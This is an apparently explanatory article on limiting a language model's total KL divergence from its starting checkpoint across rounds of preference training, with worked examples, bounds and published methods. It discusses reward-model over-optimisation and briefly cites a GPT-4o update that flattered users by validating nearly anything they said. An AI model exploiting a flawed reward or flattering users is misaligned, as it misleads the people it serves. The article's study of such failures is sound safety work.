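# Limiting total divergence from the starting model across rounds of preference training

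## What is a divergence budget, and why measure it from the starting checkpoint?

A divergence budget is a limit on how far preference training may move a language model from its starting checkpoint. The limit applies across all rounds of training, and it comes with a rule for what the developer does when the model reaches it.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and writes by repeatedly drawing tokens from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, then on example answers to instructions in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, which comes next, people or a program standing in for them compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the preferred kind. The starting checkpoint, π0, is the supervised model before preference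 training begins. It is a natural fixed reference point because it has learned to imitate chosen example answers and no one has yet trained it to increase a score.

### One round of training, then several

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, divide a round into three steps. The current model writes two answers to each of a set of prompts, and a judge marks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, until it tends to score the preferred answers higher. Last, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise that score, less a penalty for departing from an anchor. For a prompt x and a response y, training tries to raise

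R(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_anchor(y|x) ]

where R is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and β sets the price of departure. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, reports that most implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this family. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, but its formula also contains an anchor and a β.

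One round of preference training is often not enough. As the model changes, its answers look less like the ones the reward model was trained on, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. Developers therefore repeat the cycle. The model from the last round writes new pairs of answers, a judge compares them, and training resumes.

The second round also needs an anchor, and practice differs on which model to use. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), preference training almost always anchors to the initial supervised model, whereas PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, originally anchored to its own previous iterate. *SPOGW* (2025) treats the initial model and the last round's checkpoint as equally open choices, and notes that some researchers working on long-chain reasoning models consider an anchor unnecessary. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains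 a model to explain the internal features of neural networks, anchors its first round of DPO to the supervised model and its second to the model the first round produced. Replacing the anchor with the current model is called a refresh.

| | Round 1 penalises | Round 2 penalises | Round 3 penalises | No penalty on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor stays at π0 | π1 leaving π0 | π2 leaving π0 | π3 leaving π0 | the step from π1 to π2, or from π2 to π3 |
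| Anchor refreshed | π1 leaving π0 | π2 leaving π1 | π3 leaving π2 | the distance of π2 or π3 from π0 |

The lower right-hand cell is the reason to have a budget. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in the refreshed loop, each update is constrained but the cumulative movement can take the model away from π0. According to the paper, the loop in effect maximises the reward with no penalty.

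In an idealised case, we can calculate exactly how much freedom this gives. When a round solves its objective perfectly, the new model's probability for each response is the anchor's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. A second round with a refreshed anchor multiplies by the same factor again. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that K such rounds produce the same model as a single round anchored to π0 with the penalty cut from β to β/K. Suppose π0 gives an answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model scores it one point above every alternative. With β at 1, the model gives that answer about 2.7 times in a thousand after one round and 96 percent of the time after ten rounds with refreshed anchors.

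In practice, developers usually retrain the reward model between rounds, and no optimiser solves the problem exactly. If the reward changes from round to round, the same algebra still applies and the successive rewards add up in the exponent, so an error shared by all the reward models accumulates while their separate errors partly cancel.

There are still good reasons to refresh the anchor. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) points out that if a fixed anchor π0 gives a later round's preferred response almost no probability, a model that learns to produce that response incurs an arbitrarily large penalty. Refreshing can also give better results. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model for three rounds on mathematics problems. The supervised model solved 77.5 percent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word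 problems, and 46.1 percent of the harder MATH set. With a fixed anchor, the figures rose to 79.9 and 48.0 percent; with a refreshed one, they rose to 83.9 and 51.2 percent. They suspect that refreshing helps here because checking a final answer gives a more accurate reward than the learned scores common in chat training. That seems plausible, and it suggests that the gain might not carry over to training that relies on learned scores.

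Refreshing the anchor, however, can carry errors forward. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that if noisy preferences distort one round's model, the refreshed anchor brings that distortion into the next round's objective, where it may grow. Wolf and colleagues raise a similar concern about continuing from the latest model, since later training may not remove what an earlier round introduced. Restarting every round from π0 with better preference data avoids the problem but wastes the computation already used to train the earlier models. A divergence budget is meant as a compromise that lets the anchor move while monitoring the distance from π0.

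### Measuring the distance

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt it is

KL(πk‖π0) = E [ log ( πk(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from πk

The term in brackets is the log-ratio of a response, which is the log of how many times likelier the current model is to produce it than the starting checkpoint. The divergence is the average log-ratio over responses written by the current model, and a reported figure normally averages over prompts as well. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the divergence as the evidence someone could expect to get in favour of the true author if they had to decide which of two models had produced a piece of behaviour. At zero nats, the responses provide no evidence about which model wrote them.

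KL(πk‖π0) averages over the current model's responses, so it is large when the model often writes what π0 would hardly ever have written. It increases much less when the model stops writing things that π0 would have written. A model that dropped half of π0's output (by probability) and kept the rest in proportion would have a divergence of only log 2, about 0.69 nats, whereas KL(π0‖πk) would be infinite. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. Another is that the divergences of successive rounds do not in general add up to the total.

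Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that how much a model forgets of its earlier skills closely tracks its divergence from the initial model (R² = 0.96), even when they measured divergence only on prompts from the new task. This is evidence for measuring divergence from the starting checkpoint, but they measured KL(π0‖π), while training penalises the opposite direction, KL(π‖π0), which is also what a budget normally limits.

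A response is a string of tokens, and the divergence of the whole breaks down neatly over its parts. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Now average over what πk writes. At any position, with the earlier text held fixed, the average log-ratio of the next token is simply the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Hence the chain rule:

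KL(πk‖π0) = E [ KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T ]

where KL₁ is the divergence at the first token, KL₂ at the second, T is the length of the response, and the average again runs over responses from πk. Cohen and colleagues use the same identity for an agent's whole lifetime of actions.

Training logs are easy to misread because divergence adds up over the tokens in a response. An average of 0.02 nats per token means that a typical token has become about 2 percent likelier than under π0. Over a 500-token response, that adds up to 10 nats, and a response with a log-ratio of 10 is about 22,000 times likelier than under π0. Over 50 tokens, the same average gives 1 nat. If a developer quotes a budget without saying whether it limits the total or the per-token average, readers can misjudge it by a factor of several hundred. Limiting only the per-token average also lets the total grow as responses get longer.

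Best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score, gives a sense of scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate its divergence from that model as log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and about 10 for the best of 60,000. They warn against reading too much into comparisons with reinforcement learning, which diverges far more for the same improvement, so 10 nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

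### What the limit is for

A divergence budget addresses the danger of over-optimization. A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and it is accurate mainly on answers like those it learned from. To study what happens when training relies on it too heavily, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The small model's score is the proxy reward, and the large model's score is the gold reward. Both rose at first, but then the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. That later stage is over-optimization. Outside the laboratory there is no gold reward to measure, so the decline can go unnoticed. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, cites the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and rolled back three days later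 because the model would validate nearly anything a user told it. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics.

The general remedy is soft optimization, which means improving the score only to a limited degree relative to a distribution one already trusts. Cohen and colleagues collect theoretical results in which near-maximal reward is itself a bad sign, because an imperfect reward leaves out things that people care about, and the highest scores come from sacrificing them. A policy that stays close to a trusted one gives up some possible gains, but outcomes that the trusted policy would almost never bring about should remain rare.

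The clearest version of the idea is the quantilizer. Cohen and colleagues credit Taylor (2016), among others, with investigating it, and they regard it as a close relative of the KL penalty. A quantilizer ranks everything the trusted distribution might produce by score, keeps the best fraction q, and samples from that fraction in the original proportions. If q is 1 percent, each response it keeps becomes exactly 100 times more likely, and every other response becomes impossible. Because no response's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q, the quantilizer's expected harm is bounded. Its divergence from the trusted distribution is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats in this example. A preference-trained model 4.6 nats from π0 has the same average log-ratio, but its log-ratios for individual responses can exceed 4.6.

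### The budget as a rule

After every round, a team might sample one response from the new model to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, compute each response's log-ratio against π0, and average them. If the average exceeds 10 nats, the team discards the round and keeps the previous model. The numbers are only illustrative, but any working budget requires the same four choices.

1. What the team compares. Here it is the new model against π0, over whole responses, in the direction KL(πk‖π0), on a stated set of prompts. The prompts matter more than they may seem to, since a model that has changed greatly on medical questions can look unmoved on a sample of recipes.
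2. How the team estimates the figure. No one can sum over every possible response, so the team averages over a sample. It needs a stored copy of π0 to score the responses, whichever anchor the training used.
3. Where the limit lies. Nothing in the definition of KL divergence supplies the number. A sensible limit depends on the length of the answers, the quality of the reward model and the method of training.
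4. What happens at the limit. The team might stop training, reject the last round or freeze the model where it stands.

Setting a divergence budget is different from choosing a larger β, because a penalty still lets the model move further whenever the added reward outweighs it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that after one perfectly solved round, the divergence from the anchor is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. This follows because the solution must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the anchor, which incurs no penalty. The bound is loose when β is small. Wolf and colleagues trained with a β of 0.0001, at which a gain of one point of reward allows a divergence of up to 10,000 nats. If the anchor is refreshed between rounds, the bound applies only to each round separately.

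A divergence budget takes literally Gao and colleagues' description of divergence as "a resource to be spent". Whether a budget is worth using depends on two things. The first is whether a team can measure total divergence well enough to enforce a limit, since it has only a sample of responses and a few unusual ones may account for much of the divergence. The second is whether keeping the total low offers any protection, since Gao and colleagues warn that a very small but well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small budget.

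## Why can the total not be found by adding up the rounds?

A team that refreshes its anchor usually has a divergence figure for every round, since the training penalty depends on it. Adding up these figures avoids going back to π0, but the sum can be far smaller than the total divergence because each figure is an average over a different model's responses.

### The same log-ratios, averaged differently

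Consider a single response y after K rounds. With the prompt left out of the notation, its log-ratio against π0 splits into one piece per round:

log [ πK(y) / π0(y) ] = log [ π1(y) / π0(y) ] + log [ π2(y) / π1(y) ] + … + log [ πK(y) / πK−1(y) ]

This is exact for every response, since the intermediate probabilities cancel. Total divergence is the average of the left-hand side over responses from πK, so it equals the sum of the same averages on the right:

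KL(πK‖π0) = Σk E [ log ( πk(y) / πk−1(y) ) ], with y drawn from πK

The divergence of round k on its own has the same log-ratio inside the brackets, but the average runs over that round's model:

KL(πk‖πk−1) = E [ log ( πk(y) / πk−1(y) ) ], with y drawn from πk

The two averages are guaranteed to agree only for the last round. After ten rounds, the logged figure for round one is still an average over π1's responses. The total depends on how much more likely round one made the responses that π10 writes, which the nine later rounds may have made common.

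Divergence adds up over the tokens of a response because they are successive parts of one response and the same two models are compared throughout. It need not add up over rounds, because each round replaces one of the models. Research on differential privacy, which limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person, covers both situations. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, shows that when an analyst releases several statistics about the same data, the bounds on privacy loss add up, which makes a privacy budget workable. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy: Simplifications, Extensions, and Lower Bounds*, prove that when someone changes a dataset one person at a time, the privacy loss between the first version and the last can be k² times as large after k changes as after one. Rounds of preference training resemble the changing dataset,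 so a privacy budget is a misleading analogy for them.

### KL divergence has no triangle inequality

The sum of the rounds is not even a safe overestimate of the total, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. That rule holds for ordinary distances and says that the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Cohen and colleagues give a short proof that KL divergence violates it. They write π for a proposed policy, β for a base policy (not the penalty of the same name) and τ for a trusted one, and show that for any ε > 0, KL(π‖τ) can be infinite even if KL(π‖β) ≤ ε and KL(τ‖β) ≤ ε.

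The proof uses coins. Let τ be a coin that never lands heads, and let π and β be identical coins that land heads with probability min(ε, 1)/2. The divergence of π from β is zero. The divergence of τ from β is small, because τ always lands tails and β nearly always does. But the divergence of π from τ is infinite, because π sometimes lands heads, which is impossible under τ.

This settles the general point, but it does not describe a sequence of training rounds. Both small divergences are measured to β, whereas in training each model is compared with the one before it. If τ were the starting checkpoint and β the model after one round, the first round's divergence would be KL(β‖τ), which is infinite, and the team would notice at once. To show how the total can grow while each round's divergence stays small, we need examples that compare each model with its predecessor.

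### Steady drift

Suppose the reward model's scores for π0's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If each round is solved exactly, with a refreshed anchor and a β of 1, it raises the mean by 1 and leaves the variance unchanged. Such training reweights responses only by their scores, so the divergence between two models equals the divergence between their score distributions.

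For two normal distributions with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the means. If each round moves the mean by 1 in the same direction, each model diverges from the previous one by 0.5 nats, and ten rounds add up to 5 nats. But the mean has moved by 10, so the divergence from the starting model is 10²/2, or 50 nats.

The identity accounts for the missing 45 nats. In round k, a response with score s has a log-ratio of s − k + ½. Responses from πk have an average score of k, so their log-ratio averages 0.5, which is the logged figure. Responses from π10 have an average score of 10, so round one contributes 9.5 nats to the total, round two contributes 8.5, and so on, down to 0.5 for round ten.

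In general, K equal steps in the same direction produce K² times as much divergence as one step. Bun and Steinke use the normal distribution to show that their k² bound cannot be improved.

*Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the worst case for two steps between normal distributions of any mean and variance. If the steps have small divergences ε1 and ε2, the total is at most about ε1 + ε2 + 2√(ε1ε2), which is four times a single step when the two are equal. For larger steps the multiple can be higher, and two steps of 1 nat each can give a total of 8.14 nats. In the worst case, the mean stays fixed and the distribution widens twice along the same direction. Xiao and colleagues point out that researchers in safe reinforcement learning have used an earlier, looser bound to extend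 a one-step safety guarantee to several steps, and that the new bound is half as large for small equal steps. But a language model's distribution over responses is not normal, and no such bound exists for distributions in general.

### A rare response

Suppose that π0 gives a certain response a probability of e^−100. For example, a 100-token response has this probability if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 1/e, or about 37 percent. Round one raises the response's probability to 0.001, and round two raises it to 0.1. The probabilities of all other responses stay the same relative to one another.

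In round one, the response's log-ratio is about 93, but π1 produces it only once in a thousand samples, so it contributes 0.093 nats to the average. All other responses become slightly less likely, which brings the round's divergence down to 0.092 nats. Round two makes the response 100 times more likely, a log-ratio of 4.6, and has a divergence of 0.37 nats. The two rounds add up to 0.46 nats. But π2 produces this response a tenth of the time, and its log-ratio against π0 is now 97.7, so the total divergence of π2 from π0 is about 9.7 nats, 21 times the sum.

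Most of the total comes from round one, even though that round's own figure was the smaller of the two. The response already had a log-ratio of 93 after round one, but it was still too rare to affect the average much, and a modest sample could easily have missed it. Round two then made the response common.

The total divergence can exceed the sum of the rounds by any factor. Let π0's probability for the response be e^−M for some large M, and let training raise it to ε/M in round one and to ε/log M in round two. Each round adds at most ε nats when measured from the model before it, but the total divergence from π0 is roughly εM/log M, which grows without limit as M increases. Multiplying the sum by a fixed safety factor therefore can't guarantee an upper bound on the total.

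More information about the log-ratios can help bound the total. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Rothblum, 2016) starts from the same split of the log-ratio and bounds the total for two steps whose log-ratios cluster tightly around their averages. To a first approximation, the bound is the sum of the two divergences plus the product of the two spreads. But a logged average does not include the spread, and the rare response badly violates the clustering condition because its log-ratio is 93 when nearly all the others are close to zero.

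### When the sum is too large

Rounds can also undo each other. If round one raises the mean score by 1 and round two lowers it again, each round's divergence is 0.5 nats and the sum is 1, but the model is back at π0 and the total is zero. Measured under the final model, round one contributes −0.5 nats, which cancels the 0.5 from round two. The reversal can't be seen in the logs because the divergence logged for each round is never negative. If round two had instead changed an unrelated quality of the responses by the same amount, the total would have equalled the sum.

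Which case should we expect from preference training? For exactly solved rounds with a refreshed anchor, the log-ratio in round k is that round's reward divided by β, less a constant for each prompt. The identity then gives a simple formula for the error:

total − sum = (1/β) Σk ( average of Rk under πK − average of Rk under πk )

Here Rk is the reward model used in round k. The sum is smaller than the total whenever the final model scores higher on the earlier reward models, taken together, than the models trained on them did at the time. For example, if β is 0.1 and the second of two rounds raises the score on the first reward model by one point, the total exceeds the sum by 10 nats. The total should therefore exceed the sum when successive rounds keep raising much the same score. When a later reward model corrects an earlier one's mistake, the sum can be larger than the total.

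van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give a more general version, known as the Pythagorean inequality. Suppose that π1 is the closest model to π0, in KL divergence, among all models that reach a certain average reward. Then any other model that reaches it has a total divergence from π0 of at least its divergence from π1 plus the divergence of π1 from π0. In this setting the sum is a lower bound on the total, and a budget needs an upper bound.

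### Measures that do compose

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one set of responses. It runs from 0 for identical models to 1 for models with no responses in common. If it is 0.2, something that happened 1 percent of the time under one model happens at most 21 percent of the time under the other. It obeys the triangle inequality, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits it to √(KL/2). Putting the two together gives

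TV(πK, π0) ≤ √(κ1/2) + √(κ2/2) + … + √(κK/2)

where κk is the KL divergence of round k. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, a proposal for models that update part of themselves while working on a problem, prove this as a theorem on cumulative drift. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses the same argument to bound how far a policy moves over many updates.

The bound quickly becomes uninformative. A round of 0.5 nats contributes √0.25, or 0.5, so two such rounds bring the bound to 1, which any two models satisfy. A single round of 2 nats has the same effect, and over a 500-token response 2 nats is only 0.004 per token. The bound is informative over many rounds only if the divergences per round are tiny or shrink quickly. *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games* (2026) analyses a method in which the limit on each step's divergence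 shrinks in proportion to the inverse cube of the step number. The square roots then add up to at most 2.612 times the first one, however long training runs. If the first step's limit were 0.02 nats, the total variation distance could never exceed 0.27.

Ordinary training lacks this assurance. The same paper considers PPO, which clips each update to discourage large changes in probability. On steps where the clip is inactive, noise in the training signal alone gives each step a minimum expected divergence, so the sum over such steps grows in proportion to their number. This result applies only to those steps, and the paper does not claim that PPO's drift is unlimited in practice.

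Zou and Donz caution that their theorem holds for one fixed history (for a chat model, one prompt), and that a limit measured on training data does not automatically control divergence on prompts outside that data.

Even a tight limit on total variation distance would be a poor substitute for a KL budget, because an absolute difference cannot distinguish a familiar behaviour that became more common from one that was previously almost impossible. In the rare-response example, the distance from π0 to π2 is 0.1, and it would be the same if the response's probability had risen from 10 to 20 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises expected reward under a total-variation limit, the only actions that become likelier are ones that maximise expected reward, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. If the reward is flawed, those may be actions the limit was meant to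 keep rare.

Max-ratio divergence composes in a more useful way. It is the log of the largest factor by which any response became more likely. If no response became more than 3 times likelier in round one or more than 4 times likelier in round two, none can be more than 12 times likelier overall. Taking logs turns the product into a sum:

D∞(πK‖π0) ≤ D∞(π1‖π0) + D∞(π2‖π1) + … + D∞(πK‖πK−1)

KL divergence is never larger than max-ratio divergence, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. Van Erven and Harremoës show this in a more general form. The sum on the right is therefore also an upper bound on the total KL divergence. Mironov proves a mixed version for Rényi divergences, a family that includes both measures. For KL divergence, this means the total is at most the last round's KL divergence plus the max-ratio divergence of everything before it.

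| | Steady drift, ten rounds | Rare response, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of per-round KL | 5 nats | 0.46 nats |
| True total KL | 50 nats | 9.7 nats |
| Bound on total variation from Pinsker's inequality | 1 (no information) | 0.64 |
| True total variation distance | almost exactly 1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of per-round max-ratio divergences | infinite | 97.7 nats |

The last row shows that the max-ratio sum is safe but can greatly overstate the total. For the rare response, it is ten times the true KL total. In the steady drift, it is infinite after a single round, because a normal distribution has no highest score, so there is no limit to how much likelier a response can become. If the reward has a finite range, an exactly solved round can add at most that range divided by β. Real training does not solve the objective exactly, so this limit is not guaranteed, and no one can search every possible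 response to find the largest ratio directly.

### Keeping the starting checkpoint

A KL budget therefore requires π0 itself, even if training already uses a reference model. As Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that model can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. In that case, the KL on a training dashboard is measured from that checkpoint rather than from π0, so it is not the total.

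The main difficulty with keeping π0 is memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts the extra copy of the model as a significant drawback of KL regularization and contrasts it with its own method of stabilising training, which needs about 2 gigabytes. A team that refreshes its anchor has to keep π0 as well as the current model and the anchor. But if the budget applies between rounds, all three don't need to be in memory at once, because the π0 checkpoint can stay on disk until the round is over.

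Hugging Face's *Training customization*, a guide to its open-source library TRL, also describes loading the reference model at 8 bits per parameter, which would halve the 14 gigabytes. The rounding slightly changes the model's probabilities, and small errors can accumulate over a long response, so full precision seems better for checking a limit on total divergence.

Scoring responses with the starting checkpoint takes much less time than generating them. In the code in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the reference model processes the finished text in one forward pass, without computing gradients. Generation is slower because it produces one token at a time, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies it as the main bottleneck in online reinforcement learning. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for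 each token. Scoring 1,000 responses of 500 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint therefore takes about 7 × 10^15 operations, which a single data-centre GPU can do in a minute or so. Penalising divergence throughout training takes more compute than checking it occasionally. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its KL-based methods add to the compute needed for GRPO, a less compute-intensive relative of PPO.

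A team with a budget for total divergence has to keep π0 for as long as training continues, because checking the budget requires responses from the newest model, which do not exist until the round has finished. The team therefore cannot use the common shortcut of computing the reference model's log-probabilities once and then discarding the model. Mintlify's *dpo trainer*, a guide to DPO training in TRL, describes a setting that does this, which DPO allows when the pairs of responses are fixed before training begins.

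## Which methods cap the distance from the start, and what do they do at the limit?

The closest published match to a divergence budget comes from image generation. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) refresh the anchor during training but stop once it has moved a set distance from the original model. Methods for language models often measure similar distances but use them for other purposes, such as deciding when to refresh the anchor, how heavily to penalise the model or when to abandon a failing run.

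### A cap on the anchor

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. Kang and colleagues used a version of DPO adapted to diffusion to train each of two open text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and SDXL, on pairs of images that people had ranked. The pretrained model serves as π0, and the procedure has four steps.

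1. Training begins with the pretrained model as the anchor.
2. Every τ training steps, the program replaces the anchor with the current model.
3. The program estimates how far the anchor has moved from the pretrained model, using a few of the preferred images in the training batch.
4. Once the estimate exceeds a threshold δ, the program freezes the anchor near that point. Training goes on, but the refreshes stop.

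Kang and colleagues tried refresh intervals (τ) of 32, 64 and 128 steps, and set δ to 0.005 for SD1.5 and 0.003 for SDXL. An SD1.5 run lasted 1,000 steps, so an interval of 32 allowed up to 31 refreshes. Without the cap, refreshing that often ruined the model, and its images no longer looked plausible. They suspect that an anchor that can no longer make good images also can't keep the trained model from drifting. With the cap, the model beat the fixed-anchor baseline at all three intervals.

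Five automatic scorers compared each trained variant's images with the pretrained model's images for the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained SD1.5 model won, averaged over the scorers.

| Training method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed anchor (baseline) | 69.4 |
| Fixed anchor, learning rate five times higher | 24.4 |
| Fixed anchor, β cut from 5,000 to 1,000 | 69.5 |
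| Anchor returned to the pretrained model at the limit | 69.6 |
| Capped refresh alone | 76.8 |
| Full method: capped refresh, plus more weight on the early, noisiest steps | 78.8 |

Capped refreshing accounts for most of the gain. Cutting β to a fifth also loosens the limits on the model, but it changed almost nothing, so moving the anchor probably helps not only by loosening them.

Tightening the cap, δ, to 0.001 lowered the full method's average win rate to 74.8 percent, and loosening it to 0.025 lowered the rate to 71.5 percent. Kang and colleagues chose δ by experiment and expect the best value to differ between models, so their δ doesn't measure how far a model can move before something goes wrong.

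It is also unclear how much the images improved. All five scorers are learned models, and several of them are reward models of the kind that over-optimization exploits. PickScore, on which the full method won 90 percent of comparisons, comes from the same project as the training pairs. Results were more mixed on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its description and was not built to predict preferences. The win rate by CLIP rose from 61.0 to 64.6 percent on the main test prompts but fell from 59.5 to 57.8 percent on a second set, HPDv2. The gains were also much smaller when Kang and colleagues added their method to two other training algorithms, at 1.1 and 0.6 points on the main prompts.

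One gap in the method as a divergence budget is that it caps the anchor's divergence, not the trained model's. While the refreshes continue, each new anchor is a copy of the trained model, so the measured divergence applies to both. After the anchor is frozen, only the training penalty keeps the trained model near it, and the method no longer measures how far the trained model has moved from the pretrained model. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so staying close to the frozen anchor does not limit the total. Kang and colleagues considered constraining the trained model directly but decided that this could stop it from exploring better solutions.

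The other gap is in how the divergence is estimated. A true KL divergence of the anchor from the pretrained model would average over images that the anchor produces. Kang and colleagues instead average over preferred images from the training data, comparing how accurately the two models remove noise from them. The result can be negative, which a KL divergence never is, so they take its absolute value before comparing it with δ. A value near zero does not show that the models are alike, because two models can remove noise from the same training images equally well and still generate quite different images.

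### Similar readings, used differently

A method can also replace the anchor when divergence passes a threshold. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) train language models on preference pairs ordered from easy to hard, and argue that a fixed anchor becomes outdated as the pairs change. Every 100 steps, they check the model's divergence from its current anchor, averaged over the last 100 batches. If the average exceeds 0.05, the current model becomes the new anchor and the running estimate resets to zero.

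This threshold works almost in reverse to the one Kang and colleagues use, because crossing it lets the model move further. The program doesn't track the distance from π0. If the model drifted steadily in one direction, ten refreshes at 0.05 nats each would leave it 5 nats from the start.

Li and colleagues found that the threshold made a modest difference. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, thresholds of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10 gave scores of 40.1, 41.2 and 39.2 percent. Repeated runs at 0.05 had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. All the curriculum methods they compared used the same mechanism, so their main results do not show how much it contributes.

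Sometimes the word "budget" refers to a single update. *LoGRA* (2026), a method for making reinforcement learning more efficient, predicts the KL divergence that a proposed update would cause and shrinks the update if the prediction exceeds a budget δ. Predicted divergence grows with the square of the update's size, so if the predicted divergence is 4δ, the method cuts the update to at most half its size. Each update has its own budget, so the total divergence can keep growing. The method can also lower δ gradually, which slows the drift late in training but doesn't limit the total.

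An older technique does aim at a particular divergence from the start. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, recounts, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL in 2019, in the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models. A controller then adjusted the penalty β throughout training:

e = (KL − target) / target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

Suppose the target divergence is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller caps at 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent per update. At that rate, β doubles after 35 updates.

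The controller adjusts β to move the KL toward a target. When the KL is too high, β rises but training continues, so the model can spend a long time above the target. When the KL is too low, β falls and the model moves further from the anchor, even if it had already improved enough. Lambert notes that runs with different random seeds finish at about the same KL, which makes experiments easier to compare. The target would apply to the total divergence only if the anchor stayed at π0.

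Hugging Face has since deleted the controller from TRL, and according to Lambert most developers now use a small fixed β or no penalty. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead penalise distance from both the starting checkpoint and the current model.

Developers can also watch how fast the divergence grows. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) search for good training settings with many short trials on small models. They abandon a trial if its KL divergence grows by more than 15 percent per step for five steps in a row, on the grounds that growth that fast usually leads to instability. They also abandon it if the reward keeps falling or stays at zero. Without these early stops, the search found worse settings in the same time, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped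 from 88.2 to 86.4 percent.

That rule saves computation, but it would be a poor way to limit total divergence. Five steps of 15 percent growth only double the divergence, so the rule could end a trial that had moved from 0.001 to just over 0.002 nats. A trial whose divergence grew by 14 percent per step would never trigger the rule, even though its divergence would be about 700 times larger after 50 steps.

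### When the model reaches the limit

Unless the limit is built into the policy network itself, a team whose model reaches it has to decide whether to freeze the anchor, go back to π0, mix the new model with an earlier one, reject the last round or stop training.

Freezing the anchor, as Kang and colleagues do, is the least disruptive choice. The team keeps its gains, and training continues against a reference that still produces good output. But it is also the weakest, because the model can keep moving. To enforce a budget this way, a team would have to keep measuring the trained model after the freeze and be ready to take a stronger step.

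At the limit, a method can reset either the anchor or the trained model to π0. Kang and colleagues tried the milder option, returning only the anchor to the pretrained model. The average win rate was 69.6 percent, almost the same as with an anchor that never moved. They attribute this to the original model's pull being too strong to allow much exploration. Restarting the trained model from the supervised checkpoint brings the divergence back to zero.

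Mixing a new model with the old one is a compromise between keeping the new model and discarding it. Two models with the same architecture have matching sets of weights, and a weighted average of the two sets often gives a working model with some of the properties of each. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) uses such averages at three points. During training, the anchor for the KL penalty is a moving average of the model's own recent weights. The method then merges several models trained separately from the same starting point. Finally, it mixes the merged model with the one that the round began from, and starts the next round from the result. The aim is a better trade-off between reward and divergence, since a KL penalty protects what the model learned in pretraining but also limits the reward.

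The last of these mixing steps seems to lead back toward π0, but how far back depends on what the developer mixes in. Wolf and colleagues use the same step in their experiments and write it as

start of round k = (1 − η) × start of round k−1 + η × end of round k−1

where η is between 0 and 1. Suppose η is one half. If training moves the weights by some amount during a round, the next round starts half that amount further along. Half of each round's movement therefore survives, and over ten rounds in the same direction the starting point moves by the equivalent of five full rounds. Mixing of this kind slows the drift without ever stopping it.

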